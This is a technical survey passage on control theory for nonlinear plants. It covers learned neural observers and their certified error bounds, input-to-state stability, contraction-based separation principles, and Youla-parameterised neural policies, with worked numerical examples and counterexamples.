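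Neural policies can easily be steeper than this. The standard bound on a network's Lipschitz constant multiplies the norms of its weight matrices, so four layers of norm 3 give a bound of 81, though the true slope may be much smaller. Steep policies also perform better on some control tasks. The fastest way to bring a mass to rest with limited force is to push fully one way and then fully the other, and a network becomes steeper as it imitates this switch more closely. Steepness does no harm when the controller receives the true state, so training with full state information does not discourage it.

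### Learned KKL observers and their error floor

A Kazantzis–Kravaris–Luenberger (KKL) observer avoids differentiating the output. It feeds the output through stable linear filters,

ṡ = As + By,

and relies on a map T from the plant state to the filter state, such that s converges to T(x) from any starting value. If T sends different plant states to different filter states, inverting it recovers x.

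In the running example T can be found by hand. One filter, ṡ = −ks + p, is enough because p is already measured. Its state converges to p/(k − 1) − d/(k − 1)², and solving for d gives

d̂ = (k − 1)p − (k − 1)²s.

With z = −(k − 1)²s, this is exactly the running example's observer.

For most nonlinear plants, T has no known formula. It solves the partial differential equation (∂T/∂x)·f(x) = A·T(x) + B·h(x), where f gives the plant's motion, h gives its output, and A and B define the filters. A solution with an inverse exists for almost any stable choice of filters if there are enough of them (five for two state variables and one output), the state stays in a bounded set, and past outputs distinguish any two states. *KKL Observer Synthesis for Nonlinear Systems via Physics-Informed Learning* (Niazi, Cao and colleagues, 2025) trains one network to approximate T, penalizing violations of the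 equation at sampled points, then freezes that network and trains a second one to invert it.

Neither network is exact, and the observer inherits both errors. Let R be the largest amount by which the first network violates the equation. The filter state then settles only within R/λ of the network's output, where λ is the rate of the slowest filter. The second network magnifies this gap by its Lipschitz constant S and adds its own inversion error E. Berin-Costain, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural KKL Observers*, turn this into a bound that a computer can check. For diagonal A, the eventual estimation error is at most

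S·R/λ + E.

The program α,β-CROWN, which bounds a network's output over a whole region, computes R, S and E. For the reverse Duffing oscillator, R is only 0.0005, but S is 236 and E is 0.06, which gives a bound of 0.181. For the Van der Pol oscillator, the bound is 0.112, and measurement noise of 1% of the peak output raises it to 0.685. The bounds hold only inside the verified region, which for the Van der Pol oscillator is a band around its limit cycle.

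Faster filters shrink R/λ but don't remove the floor. As Niazi and colleagues explain, they also squeeze the filter states for all plant states into a smaller set, so the inverse must be steeper. In the running example S is (k − 1)², so an equation error of R produces an error of about kR in d̂, which grows with k. The inversion error E does not depend on the filter rate. More training data and larger networks reduce the floor. The error bound that Niazi and colleagues prove is an average over the states the plant visits in the long run, so rare states can have much larger errors.

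A different construction removes the error floor when the plant model is exact. In *Residual-Corrected Physics-Informed Neural Network KKL Observers with Input-to-State Stability Guarantees*, Berin-Costain, Liu and Morris (2026) build the first network from layers with an exact inverse. Their observer uses the plant equations to compute how far the network violates the differential equation at the current estimate, and adds that amount to the filter equation. The encoded true state then solves the observer's equation exactly, whatever the weights. Without noise, the late error on the Van der Pol oscillator is about 5 × 10⁻¹¹, the accuracy of the numerical integration, compared with 7 × 10⁻⁴ for the observer of Niazi and colleagues. On the chaotic Lorenz system, the errors are 3 × 10⁻⁹ and 1.2, respectively.

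Noise still causes error. On the oscillator, noise of size 0.001 leaves an average error of 0.0009, not much below the older observer's 0.0012. The convergence proof also needs conditions that Berin-Costain, Liu and Morris checked only at sampled points in a thin tube around the encoded state. The sampled convergence rate for the oscillator was 0.17, compared with 1.5 for the filters before the correction. If the plant model is itself a fitted network, the correction uses the wrong f, and the difference between the fitted f and the true one brings back the error floor.

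*Learning a Contracting KKL-observer with Local Optimal Guarantees* (2026) presents another observer. Any two of its trajectories approach each other, and it imitates a minimum-energy estimator near the true state. The paper leaves bounds on the approximation error to future work. The learned KKL observers of Niazi et al. and Berin-Costain et al. all estimate the state of a plant that has no control input. A control input changes the equation that T has to solve.

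### A neural observer with a matrix-inequality certificate

*Learning Provable Neural Network Observer for Uncertain Dynamical Systems* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps an adjustable gain and includes the input. It splits the plant into a known linear part and a lumped disturbance q, which contains all nonlinear terms and outside forces. The observer estimates both the state and q. Its correction is a network applied to (y − ŷ)/ε, where ŷ is the predicted output and a smaller ε makes the observer faster.

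The certificate is a quadratic Lyapunov function for the scaled estimation error. To show that it decreases for every error, Wang and colleagues use only the fact that the output of each tanh in the network lies between zero and its input. This reduces the requirement to a single matrix inequality in the weights, which holds if the largest eigenvalue of a certain matrix is negative. That matrix grows with the number of neurons, and a standard solver that handled 9 neurons in under a second found no solution for 128 and failed for 576.

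Training therefore has two stages. The first samples many estimation errors and penalises the network wherever the Lyapunov function does not decrease fast enough. This takes little compute, and each sample that passes guarantees a fast enough decrease throughout a small ball around it. The second stage lowers the largest eigenvalue by gradient descent until the matrix inequality holds. For a model of the X-29 aircraft and a network of 576 neurons, the two stages took 895 seconds, compared with 2,210 seconds for the second stage alone from a random start. The estimation error was 0.22 with both stages, 0.27 with only the second and 1.03 with only the first.

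The certified observer reduced errors in simulated control tasks. A quadrotor landing in the air cushion near the ground had a tracking error of 2.20 m with a standard PID controller. Adding Neural Lander, an earlier learned compensator trained on 40,000 data points, reduced the error to 0.57 m. Adding the neural observer instead reduced it to 0.15 m. An underwater vehicle crossing a wake of vortices had an error of 0.050 m with the neural observer, compared with 0.096 m with a classical observer that also estimates disturbances.

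The guarantee covers only the estimation error, not the whole loop, and it assumes that q changes at a rate of at most a constant M_w. Even then, the error need not go to zero. Near zero error, the disturbance's contribution shrinks in proportion to the error while the stabilising terms shrink with its square, so the Lyapunov function stops decreasing at an error of order εM_w. A smaller ε reduces the remaining error but amplifies measurement noise.

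The bound M_w also depends on the controller, because q contains the plant's nonlinear terms and its rate of change therefore depends on how the state moves. In the running example with k = 1.5, x(0) = 2.6 and e(0) = 1, the lumped disturbance x²(u + d) changes at a rate of about 11 at the start and about 590 at time 1, shortly before the escape. No finite M_w covers this trajectory, although the estimation error decays throughout. The quadrotor has a milder version of this dependence, since the force from the air cushion is proportional to the commanded thrust, which the controller computes by subtracting the observer's estimate of that force.

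### The circle between accuracy and control

A learned observer is accurate where it had training data. The state stays in that region only if the control is good, and good control requires an accurate observer.

In the running example with k = 10, x(0) = 9 and an initial error e(0) = 1, the product x(0)e(0) = 9 is below the limit of 11, so the loop converges, but x first climbs to 32. Suppose the observer is a network that works only for |x| up to 10. Under state feedback x only shrinks, so training recordings that start in this range never leave it. When the controller uses the estimate instead, x passes 10 at time 0.013, when the error is still 0.87. If the estimate stops improving from then on, x becomes infinite at about time 0.13, even though the controller works from every start under state feedback and the observer converges on every trajectory in its training data.

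One could detect this failure by testing the policy with the true state, the estimator on trajectories from that policy, and then the two together, all on the same plants. Wang and colleagues ran a similar test. They randomly changed the X-29's A and C matrices by up to half their norm, ran state feedback on the estimate for 20 seconds, and counted a run as successful if the state stayed within a distance of 3 of the origin. At the largest change, 49 of 100 runs succeeded with a linear observer, 52 with a 128-neuron network and 56 with a 576-neuron network. Among successful runs, the tracking error fell from 0.205 with the linear observer to 0.012 with the largest network. The better observer therefore made successful runs much more accurate but added few successes.

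This doesn't show that the observer caused the failures, since every run used the estimate and none used the true state. The changes were also large. A typical change to an entry of A was about 4 in size, larger than every original entry outside the first row. Feedback of the true state might have failed on many of these plants too.

The quadrotor is a clearer case of two parts that do worse together. On take-off, the PID controller alone had a tracking error of 0.126 m, and adding Neural Lander raised it to 0.244 m. Yet Neural Lander's error in predicting the disturbance was about ten times smaller on take-off than on landing (0.18 against 1.73 m/s² on average), where adding it had helped. The prediction error was therefore not a guide to whether Neural Lander would improve tracking.

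The fast-observer theorem avoids the circularity because the estimate becomes accurate before the state can leave the region. The same argument applies to a learned observer if it also converges in that time and its error floor stays below what the policy tolerates throughout the region. In the example with x(0) = 9, the state stays below 10 only if k is at least 60, and an observer that fast turns noise of 0.01 in p into noise of 0.59 in the estimate of d.

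## Conditions under which controller and observer can be designed separately

The alternative to a fast observer is a controller that tolerates the estimation error for as long as it lasts. If the state stays bounded under any bounded error and converges whenever the error tends to zero, then stability does not depend on how fast the observer is or where the plant starts.

### Controllers that tolerate any vanishing error

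With the estimate in the control law, the plant obeys ẋ = f(x, π(x − e)), and one can treat e as an input from outside. The loop is input-to-state stable (ISS) with respect to e if every solution satisfies

|x(t)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) + γ(largest |e| up to time t).

The function β bounds the effect of the starting point and decays to zero as t grows. The gain γ is zero when the error is zero and increases with the size of the error.

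If the error converges to zero, so does the state. For any tolerance δ > 0, there is a time T after which the error is small enough to keep the γ term below δ/2. The state at T is finite because the bound held until then, so the same bound applies with T as the starting time. The β term then decays below δ/2, and |x| stays below δ from that point on. Dashkovskiy (2025) notes in *Introduction to input-to-state stability* that an input converging to zero forces the state to converge to zero in stable linear systems and in ISS systems, but not in nonlinear systems generally.

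In the running example with u = −d̂, the loop ẋ = −x + x²e is not ISS. A constant error of 0.1 sends every x above 10 to infinity. Now add a term to the controller, u = −d̂ − x³, which gives

ẋ = −x + x²e − x⁵.

With V = x²/2, the rate of change is V̇ = −x² + x³e − x⁶. Since x³e is at most x⁶ + e²/4,

V̇ ≤ −x² + e²/4,

and therefore |x(t)| ≤ |x(0)|·exp(−t) + ½·(largest |e|). The loop is ISS with gain ½, so every observer whose error converges now gives global convergence, however slow it is. From x(0) = 2.6 and e(0) = 1 with k = 1.5, the old loop became infinite at time 1.30. The new one has x below 0.74 by then.

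The extra term is an example of a general method called nonlinear damping. Suppose V is a Lyapunov function under state feedback, and an error e in the control adds ae to V̇, where a depends on the state (in the example, a = x³). Subtracting a from the control adds −a² to V̇, and ae − a² is at most e²/4. Sontag explains in *Stability and Stabilization* that a feedback that cancels the nonlinearities and then stabilises the remaining linear system generally lacks this kind of robustness, but that every stabilisable plant has another feedback that provides it.

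At x = 10, the damping term −x³ requires 1,000 units of control effort. The −x term in the milder repair from earlier, u = −d̂ − x, requires 10. That controller also gives ISS, with gain 1 instead of ½.

### Sensor errors are harder than actuator errors

The damping term in the running example uses x, which a sensor measures exactly. In general, the controller has to compute the damping from the same faulty estimate whose error the damping is meant to counteract. Damping also makes the control law steeper, which magnifies the effect of that error.

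In 1995, Randy Freeman showed that this conflict can be impossible to resolve. He constructed a plant that a continuous state feedback stabilises from every initial state with exact measurements. But under any continuous, time-invariant feedback of the measured state, arbitrarily small sensor errors can drive the plant's state to infinity in finite time.

A milder version of the problem already occurs with one state variable. Take

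ẋ = −x·cos(2x²) + u·sin(x²).

The feedback u = −2x·sin(x²) turns this plant into ẋ = −x. But the direction in which the control pushes depends on the sign of sin(x²), which flips every time x² grows by π, or about every 0.016 in x near x = 100. Suppose the sensor sticks at a reading m near 100 where sin(m²) = 0. The control is then constant, and it pushes outward in the band between m and the next zero of sin(x²), either just above m or just below it. In the middle of that band, where |sin(x²)| = 1, the plant's own motion is also outward. At the band's outer edge the sine is zero, so the state moves inward and cannot cross. A state that starts in the middle of the band therefore stays near 100 forever, though the sensor is never wrong by more than 0.016. The same argument applies to every law that maps the reading to a control, and an even smaller error is enough farther out, so no such law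 makes this plant ISS with respect to sensor error.

A controller that also varies with time can do better. *Input-to-state stability with respect to measurement disturbances for one-dimensional systems* (1999) proves that if a continuous time-invariant feedback stabilises a one-dimensional plant with an affine input, then some continuous, periodic feedback gives that plant ISS. In the example, the control alternates between large positive and large negative values. One sign moves the state inward through a band, and the other cannot push it back out because the state can cross the band's outer edge only inwards.

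Stronger results exist for actuator errors. *Global Asymptotic Controllability Implies Input to State Stabilization* constructs feedbacks that are ISS to actuator errors for every control-affine plant that open-loop controls can steer to the origin. These feedbacks also tolerate small sensor noise. If the control law is globally Lipschitz, the control error is at most a constant times the estimation error, so ISS to actuator errors implies ISS to estimation errors.

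Few methods produce a law that is robust in this sense. *Observer-based quantized output feedback control of nonlinear systems* called the design of observers and controllers with such ISS properties largely an open problem. Bürger and colleagues look for suitable laws among optimal ones. Their law minimises the integral of q(x) + uᵀRu, where q grows at least like |x|² and R stays between fixed positive bounds. The optimal cost V is then a Lyapunov function, and an error Δu in the control raises V̇ by at most a multiple of |Δu|². If the law is globally Lipschitz, q outweighs this increase once x is large enough, so the loop is ISS.

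Separate design can also work when the control law contains some terms that grow faster than linearly. In a magnetic bearing, sensors measure the rotor's position and speed but not the magnetic flux x₃, and the optimal law contains x₃|x₃|. A fixed estimation error changes this term by an amount proportional to |x₃|, while the term itself grows like x₃². The loop therefore stays input-to-state stable (ISS), and the law works with any observer whose error converges regardless of the state.

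The theorem of Bürger and colleagues further allows the designer to multiply such a term by any function of the measured output, and here it is wrong as stated. Take the plant

ẏ = −y + y²s/(1 + s²), ṡ = −s + u,

with y measured. The law u = −(1 + y²)s is optimal in the required sense, with V = y² + (1 + y²)s² and R = 1. Let the observer for s be a copy of the second equation, so that its error decays like exp(−t), and let the first estimate be zero. The estimate then stays at zero and so does the control. From s(0) = 1, the measured variable y becomes infinite in finite time whenever y(0) exceeds 2/ln 2, about 2.9. The factor y² multiplies the estimation error just as x² does in the running example. The proof does work if the multiplying function is bounded, as it is for the bearing.

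### The small-gain condition

If the estimation error converges regardless of the state, input-to-state stability (ISS) of the plant is enough to make the joined loop stable. When the state also drives the error, the small-gain condition is one way to guarantee stability. Let γ₁ be the gain from error to state and γ₂ the gain from state to error. The joined loop is stable if γ₁(γ₂(s)) is smaller than s for every s > 0, with a margin that does not vanish as s grows.

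In the running example with a model error, where ė = −ke + εx, the loop with u = −d̂ could escape even with a perfect first estimate. Now use u = −d̂ − x³. Write X and E for the largest values of |x| and |e| over any time span. The ISS bound and the error equation give

X ≤ |x(0)| + E/2, E ≤ |e(0)| + (ε/k)X.

Substituting the second inequality into the first leaves X on both sides, and X is finite if ε/(2k) is below 1. Applying the inequalities again from later start times, as before, shows that both variables then converge to zero. For k = 10 and ε = 0.01, the product of gains ε/(2k) is 0.0005, so the loop is stable from every initial state.

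A small-gain condition doesn't account for signs or timing, so a stable loop can fail it. In this case the condition is exact, because new equilibria appear at x = ±1 and global stability is lost when ε reaches 2k.

### Contraction and a dual design for controller and observer

A system is contracting if any two of its trajectories under the same input approach each other exponentially. For ẋ = F(x), a sufficient condition is that

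(F(x) − F(z))ᵀP(x − z) ≤ −c·|x − z|²

for all x and z, where P is a positive definite matrix, |·| is the norm weighted by P, and c is the contraction rate. A contracting system with no time-varying input has exactly one equilibrium, and every trajectory converges to it.

Contraction also ensures that an added disturbance of size δ eventually moves the state by at most δ/c, which rules out the kind of escape that Teel and Hespanha constructed.

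*Output-Feedback Control of Nonlinear Systems using Control Contraction Metrics and Convex Optimization* (Manchester and Slotine, 2014) uses contraction to derive a separation principle for plants of the form ẋ = f(x) + Bu, y = Cx, where B and C may depend on time but not on the state. The design requires two ways of measuring distance between neighbouring states. Under the first, some control must always be able to shrink the distance between neighbouring trajectories. Under the second, the distance must shrink by itself whenever the two trajectories produce the same output. The search for each is a separate convex problem, with a linear matrix inequality at every state. The theorem covers convergence to any trajectory that the plant can follow, not only to an equilibrium.

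Their example is a simplified model of surge in a jet-engine compressor:

φ̇ = −ψ − (3/2)φ² − (1/2)φ³, ψ̇ = φ + u.

Here φ stands for the mass flow and ψ for the pressure rise, and only ψ is measured. Two nearby values of φ drift apart at a rate of up to 1.5, reached at φ = −1. But a difference in φ also shows up in ψ̇. Write δφ and δψ for small differences between two trajectories, and take the squared distance

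δφ² − 4δφδψ + 5δψ².

When the outputs agree (δψ = 0), its rate of change is at most −δφ², so the second condition holds everywhere. The calculation for the controller is the same with the sign of the cross term reversed. The controller and observer can therefore be designed separately, even though the plant has a cubic nonlinearity in an unmeasured variable.

Manchester and Slotine's proof that the loop combining controller and observer is stable has a weak step. They argue that the control error k(x̂) − k(x) vanishes because the estimate converges and the control law k is smooth. If the slope of k grows without bound, this also requires the state to be bounded, which is what they are trying to prove. For example, if k(x) = x³ and x grows like exp(t) while the estimation error shrinks like exp(−t), the control error still grows like exp(t).

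### A separation theorem for contracting controllers and observers

A newer theorem closes this gap by assuming a Lipschitz bound. Gokhale, Proskurnikov and colleagues (2026), in *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory*, consider a plant ẋ = F(x, u), y = h(x), a control law π, and an observer whose estimate obeys dx̂/dt = L(x̂, u, y). They make four assumptions:

- A1: under state feedback, ẋ = F(x, π(x)) is contracting with rate c_K and has its equilibrium at x*.
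- A2: π is Lipschitz with constant ℓ_K, and F is Lipschitz in u with a constant ℓ_u that is the same for every x.
- A3: the observer contains the exact plant, so L(x, u, h(x)) = F(x, u).
- A4: the observer is contracting with rate c_O, whatever signals u and y it receives.

The joined loop then converges exponentially to x* from every initial state and every initial estimate.

The proof consists of two inequalities. By A3, the true state is itself a solution of the observer's equation for the actual u and y. The estimate is another solution for the same signals, so by A4 the two approach each other:

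d|e|/dt ≤ −c_O·|e|.

This holds whatever the plant does, even if it is unstable without control. The plant, in turn, is the contracting system of A1 plus a disturbance F(x, π(x̂)) − F(x, π(x)), whose size A2 limits to ℓ_u·ℓ_K·|e|. Hence

d|x − x*|/dt ≤ −c_K·|x − x*| + ℓ_u·ℓ_K·|e|.

Solving the first inequality and inserting it in the second gives, for c_K ≠ c_O,

|x(t) − x*| ≤ |x(0) − x*|·exp(−c_K t) + ℓ_u·ℓ_K·|e(0)|·(exp(−c_O t) − exp(−c_K t))/(c_K − c_O).

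With c_K = 1, c_O = 5, ℓ_u·ℓ_K = 2 and |e(0)| = 1, the second term becomes (exp(−t) − exp(−5t))/2, which peaks at time 0.40. The estimation error adds at most about 0.27 to the distance from the equilibrium. It adds at most 0.74 if the observer is no faster than the controlled plant (c_O = 1), and at most 0.04 if c_O = 50. The observer's speed affects the size of the transient but not stability.

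The observer may contract only in a heavily weighted norm, in which a modest position error counts as a large initial error. The control error never exceeds ℓ_K·|e(0)|, with |e(0)| measured in that norm, so this product must be at least as large as any peak in the control error. Making a high-gain observer faster therefore does not reduce the bound if its peak grows in proportion to its gain.

The theorem also has a version for imperfect models. If the observer's equations are off by at most 0.1 in the example above, the estimation error settles below 0.1/5 = 0.02 and the state settles within 0.04 of its equilibrium, provided the control law does not depend on the faulty parameter. This version requires a bound on the mismatch that holds for all states. A wrong gravity coefficient in the pendulum violates that requirement because the mismatch grows in proportion to the angle.

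The running example violates A2 because the effect of u on ẋ is x²u, so no single ℓ_u works for all x. The other assumptions can all be met. Setting u = −d leaves a stable linear system, and an observer that also estimates x can contract if its correction for x grows like x⁴.

The bound can still be used on a region, but it is conservative. For |x| up to 6.6, the constant ℓ_u is 6.6², about 44. With k = 10 and e(0) = 1, the bound guarantees that the state stays in this region for x(0) up to 4.0, while the exact solution converges for any x(0) below 11. A2 is also not necessary for global stability, since the controller with the −x³ term also violates it and that loop is globally stable.

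### Plants modelled by recurrent networks

A plant model can be chosen to satisfy A2 automatically. Gokhale and colleagues use a recurrent network as the model,

ẋ = −x + Ψ(Wx + Bu), y = Cx,

where Ψ applies an activation such as tanh or ReLU to each component. These activations have slopes between 0 and 1, so the norm of B serves as ℓ_u. A linear feedback u = Kx gives another network of the same type, with W + BK in place of W. An observer that places its correction inside the activation gives one with W − LC. A single matrix inequality certifies that such a network is contracting, and after a change of variables the inequality is linear in the unknown gain. A standard solver can therefore find K and L separately.

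Some networks fail the test even though their linear approximation is stable. For two neurons with W = (0, 4; −4, 0), the linear approximation at the origin has eigenvalues −1 ± 4i, but no weighted Euclidean norm makes the network contracting for all activation slopes between 0 and 1.

Gokhale and colleagues fitted a network of eight tanh neurons to a standard model of two connected water tanks. They designed the controller and observer in this way and added a slow integral term that removes the remaining offset. In simulation, the output followed a reference that changed in steps.

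The guarantee applies to the fitted network, whose structure already excludes the failures described earlier. With tanh activations, each component ẋᵢ is −xᵢ plus a number between −1 and 1, so the state is bounded under every input. Such a model can fit recorded data from a plant with finite escape, but it cannot reproduce the escape. The convergence rate is also limited, because where the activations saturate, the observer's correction has no effect and the estimate converges at the model's own rate of 1.

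*Controller Design for Structured State-space Models via Contraction Theory* (Zakwan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for state-space models, a type of sequence model used as an alternative to transformers. The model has a single layer, in which a nonlinear map transforms the input, a linear recursion updates the state, and a second nonlinear map produces the output. Both nonlinear maps must be bi-Lipschitz, meaning that they scale distances by a factor between some μ > 0 and some ν.

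The matrix inequalities for the controller gain also require the map S to preserve the control's direction, a condition missing from the theorem. For example, S(u) = −u is bi-Lipschitz with μ = ν = 1, but it reverses every control, so a gain that stabilises an unstable plant without S will not stabilise it with S.

They tested the method on a simulated DC motor with friction and a dead zone, in which voltages below 0.4 V have no effect. They fitted a model with eight state variables to noisy data, then ran the resulting controller and observer on the original motor equations from ten random starts, with speeds between −4 and 4 radians per second. The loop was stable. The theorem does not cover this motor, because the effect of the input has slope zero in the dead zone and so no positive μ exists. The fitted model has a positive slope there because its leaky ReLU activation always has one.

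### A learned observer with a gain bound

Recurrent and state-space models get their guarantees from classical gains designed after training. In *Learning Safety-Compatible Observers for Unknown Systems*, Bae, Roh and Choi (2025) instead train the observer together with its certificate, using samples of state, input and state derivative from a plant with unknown equations. They aim for incremental ISS, which requires two copies of the observer that receive slightly different inputs and measurements to end up close together, with a known gain.

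The certificate is a function V(z₁, z₂) of two estimates that is zero only when they agree, is at least ε|z₁ − z₂|², and satisfies

V̇ ≤ −αV + ρ_u·|u₁ − u₂|² + ρ_y·|y₁ − y₂|².

This inequality involves two estimates, so it is hard to build into a network that takes only one as input. Bae and colleagues therefore train an auxiliary network that takes both, with a final layer that corrects its output wherever the inequality would fail. The actual observer is a third network, trained to match the auxiliary one. The observer's correction term is zero by construction when the estimate matches the measurement.

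If the true state is x and the estimate z, their bound on |x − z| has a term that decays like exp(−αt/2), plus

√(ρ_u/(αε))·(input error) + √(ρ_y/(αε))·(measurement error) + √(Δ/(αε)).

The quantity Δ combines the largest error of the learned plant model with the largest mismatch between the two observer networks. With α = 1 and ε = 0.2, the last term is √(5Δ), so keeping it below 0.1 requires Δ below 0.002.

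In tests on the chaotic Lorenz system with one of three variables measured, the root-mean-square error after the first second was 0.98, compared with 1.65 for a learned KKL observer. With measurement noise, the errors were 2.48 and 2.59, respectively. On a bicycle that follows a curved path, with only the sideways offset measured, the error after the first second was 0.014 without noise and 0.059 with noise.

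For the bicycle, the certified gain from measurement error to estimation error is ρ_y = 5. A measurement error of only 0.16 therefore allows an estimation error of 0.8, the half-width of the training region. The bound also depends on the largest model error over the region, which a training loss averaged over samples does not give.

They also apply the small-gain condition to a pair of coupled model neurons, each with its own observer that uses the other's estimate. The gain from each observer to the other is √(0.15/0.2), about 0.87, so the product of the two gains is 0.75. Because this is below 1, each observer could be trained without knowing the other neuron's equations. The errors were 0.11 and 0.17 on a training region that extended to 2.5 in each direction.

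The theorem in *Learning Safety-Compatible Observers* assumes that the true state and the estimate stay in the compact region that the training data cover. The paper leaves it to the controller to keep the state there despite the estimation error. In all three of its tests, the input was absent or fixed in advance, so no controller used the estimates. *Nonlinear Observers Robust to Measurement Disturbances in an ISS Sense* uses a classical notion with the same restriction. It requires an observer to be robust to sensor error only while the plant's state and input stay bounded, and some well-known observers do not meet even this requirement.

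### How often trained networks meet these conditions

Policies with tanh or ReLU activations always have a finite ℓ_K, but a large ℓ_K can let the same initial error push the state much further from the equilibrium. In the worked case, that error can add 0.27 to the distance when ℓ_u·ℓ_K = 2 and 10.7 when ℓ_u·ℓ_K = 80. The constant ℓ_u is finite for a robot arm, because torques act through the inverse of an inertia matrix that has a positive lower bound, but not for a plant like the running example.

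Contraction under the policy is the harder condition to meet, and for some tasks no policy can meet it everywhere. A policy that swings a pendulum up responds identically to the angles φ and φ + 2π, so on the unwrapped angle it has an equilibrium at every multiple of 2π, but a contracting system has only one. Policies for such tasks can satisfy A1 only in a region around one equilibrium, and the designer then has to show that the combined loop stays in that region. Even where contraction is possible, the usual reinforcement-learning reward does not encourage it, so a policy trained on reward alone would be contracting only by chance.

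A3 fails for an observer whose plant model is fitted to data, and the theorem then gives convergence to a neighbourhood at best. A4 must hold for every pair of estimates and every input signal. For the observers discussed above, a matrix inequality or a constrained training procedure enforced the guarantees. Designers of learned controllers can likewise build a contracting observer into the policy, or they can train without these conditions and then look for a single Lyapunov function for the trained closed loop.

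## Neural policies that are stable by construction with partial measurements

A policy can combine a conventional stabilising controller with a contracting observer, with only a correction left to learn. In *React to Surprises*, Barbara, Wang and colleagues (2025) design such a policy so that the loop's stability doesn't depend on the trained weights. The loop is therefore stable before, during and after training, whatever the cost function.

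### A correction driven by prediction errors

A base controller already stabilises the plant from its measurements. An observer receives the control and the measurements and predicts the output ŷ. The trainable part is a dynamical system Q whose input is the prediction error y − ŷ, which control engineers call the innovation. The policy adds Q's output ũ to the base control û:

u = û + ũ, ũ = Q(y − ŷ).

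In the pendulum loop with base control −2φ̂ − 2(dφ̂/dt), suppose Q is a constant gain g. With ũ = g(φ − φ̂), the loop's eigenvalues are −1, −1, −4 and −4 for every g. The observer receives the whole control, including the correction ũ, so u still cancels from the error equation and the correction is another decaying input to the stabilized pendulum. The same argument works for any stable Q, linear or not. If the gain acted on the measurement instead, so that ũ = gφ, the pendulum would fall over for any g above 1.

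This is the Youla parameterisation, and Q is the Youla parameter. In the 1970s, Dante Youla and Vladimír Kučera independently showed that for a linear plant the parameterisation covers every stabilising linear controller. Q can make the policy reproduce any other controller if it contains copies of that controller and the observer. It rebuilds the measurement as ŷ plus the innovation, computes what the other controller would do, and subtracts the base control. Wang, Barbara and colleagues (2021) extended the result to nonlinear controllers in *Learning over All Stabilizing Nonlinear Controllers for a Partially-Observed Linear System*, so for linear plants this form excludes no stabilising policy of the kind they consider.

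### Why training needs no constraints

Unconstrained gradient descent can easily make a stable system unstable. For example, the one-variable system q⁺ = aq + ỹ is stable only if |a| < 1. Training θ and setting a = tanh θ guarantees this, which avoids the check that training a directly would require after every step.

*Recurrent Equilibrium Networks* (Revay, Wang and Manchester, 2021) introduced a class of neural networks, RENs, that permits the same trick. A REN combines a linear recursion with a layer of activations. A fixed smooth formula turns any vector of real numbers into the weights of a REN that is contracting (trajectories under the same input approach each other exponentially) and Lipschitz. Earlier methods imposed a matrix inequality as a constraint during training, which required special solvers and limited the size of the network.

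The trick is easiest to follow in a continuous-time network that Berin-Costain and colleagues use inside an observer. Its state z has the measurement m as input and obeys

ż = ½(K − Kᵀ)z − cz − WᵀD·tanh(Wz + Um + b₁) + Bm + b₂,

where c is a fixed positive number, D is diagonal with positive entries, and all the other matrices and vectors are free. Consider the distance between two trajectories with the same m. The first term only rotates their difference. The tanh term can't increase the distance, because tanh is an increasing function and the same W appears on both sides of it. The term −cz therefore shrinks the distance at a rate of at least c for every choice of weights.

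The activations in a REN can depend on their own outputs, so the program must solve an equation at every time step, which is slow for large networks. *R2DN* (Barbara, Wang and Manchester, 2025) removes this step and reports training and inference up to ten times faster with similar performance. Removing the constraints also allows controllers with orders of magnitude more parameters, according to *PAC-Bayesian Optimal Control with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2025).

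### Which combinations keep the guarantee

Barbara and colleagues want the closed loop to be incrementally stable, meaning that it is contracting and that similar disturbance sequences produce similar motions. They want more than convergence to one equilibrium because a learned policy will meet references and disturbances that were not in its training data. Finite-gain stability is a weaker property that only bounds the size of the motion by a multiple of the size of the disturbance, plus a term for the initial state.

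They consider nonlinear dynamics, partial observation and incremental stability. Any two of these can be combined without losing the guarantee:

- For a linear plant with partial measurements, the error obeys e⁺ = (A − LC)e − Lv + w, where w is a disturbance and v is sensor noise. The control doesn't appear, so Q creates no new feedback loop.
- For a nonlinear plant with exact measurement of the whole state, the observer can predict the next state from the current one. The innovation is then the last disturbance itself, which no control can influence.
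- For a nonlinear plant with partial measurements, the control can influence the innovation. But a contracting observer keeps the innovation below a multiple of the disturbance whatever the control does, so finite-gain stability survives.

Conversely, under mild conditions on the base controller, every controller that achieves the property in each case has the Youla form with a Q of the matching kind. Incremental stability can fail when all three features are present and the disturbance is unknown.

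### One loop, two outcomes

The counterexample of Barbara and colleagues has one state variable:

x⁺ = 0.5|x| + u − η + w, y = x,

where η is a known reference signal and w an unknown disturbance. The plant is contracting without any control, so the base controller is zero. The observer is a copy of the plant without the disturbance, x̂⁺ = 0.5|x̂| + u − η, and it ignores the measurement. The Youla parameter has no memory:

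u = Q(ỹ) = min(2.5 − 5ỹ, 0).

It does nothing while the innovation ỹ = x − x̂ is at most 0.5 and pushes downwards with slope 5 above that. Consider two runs with η = 0, one starting from x = −1, x̂ = 0 and the other from x = 0, x̂ = −1.

| Step | w = 0, x from −1 | w = 0, x from 0 | w = 2, x from −1 | w = 2, x from 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −2.5 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1.25 | −6.75 | −2.75 |
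| 3 | 0.125 | 0.625 | −8.38 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 0.063 | 0.313 | 6.19 | −2.19 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.156 | −1.47 | −0.97 |
| 6 | 0.016 | 0.078 | −9.30 | −1.73 |

For example, in the fourth column, x is −6.75 and x̂ is −10 at step 2, so the innovation is 3.25 and u = 2.5 − 16.25 = −13.75. The next state is 3.375 − 13.75 + 2 = −8.375.

Without a disturbance, both runs converge to zero. With w = 2, the run from 0 settles at −13/9, about −1.44, and the run from −1 ends in a cycle through 6.31, −0.92 and −9.33. Without Q, runs from every starting point would settle at x = 4.

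The cause is the error equation,

e⁺ = 0.5|x| − 0.5|x̂| + w.

If x and x̂ are both positive, e⁺ = 0.5e + 2. If both are negative, e⁺ = −0.5e + 2. The control affects the signs of x and x̂, which determine the next error, which in turn affects the next control. In the run that settles, an error of 4/3 produces a control of −4.17, which keeps both variables negative and the error at 4/3. In the cycle, the error goes through 1.71, 2.86 and 0.57. If the plant had 0.5x in place of 0.5|x|, the error would obey e⁺ = 0.5e + w, and no control could change it.

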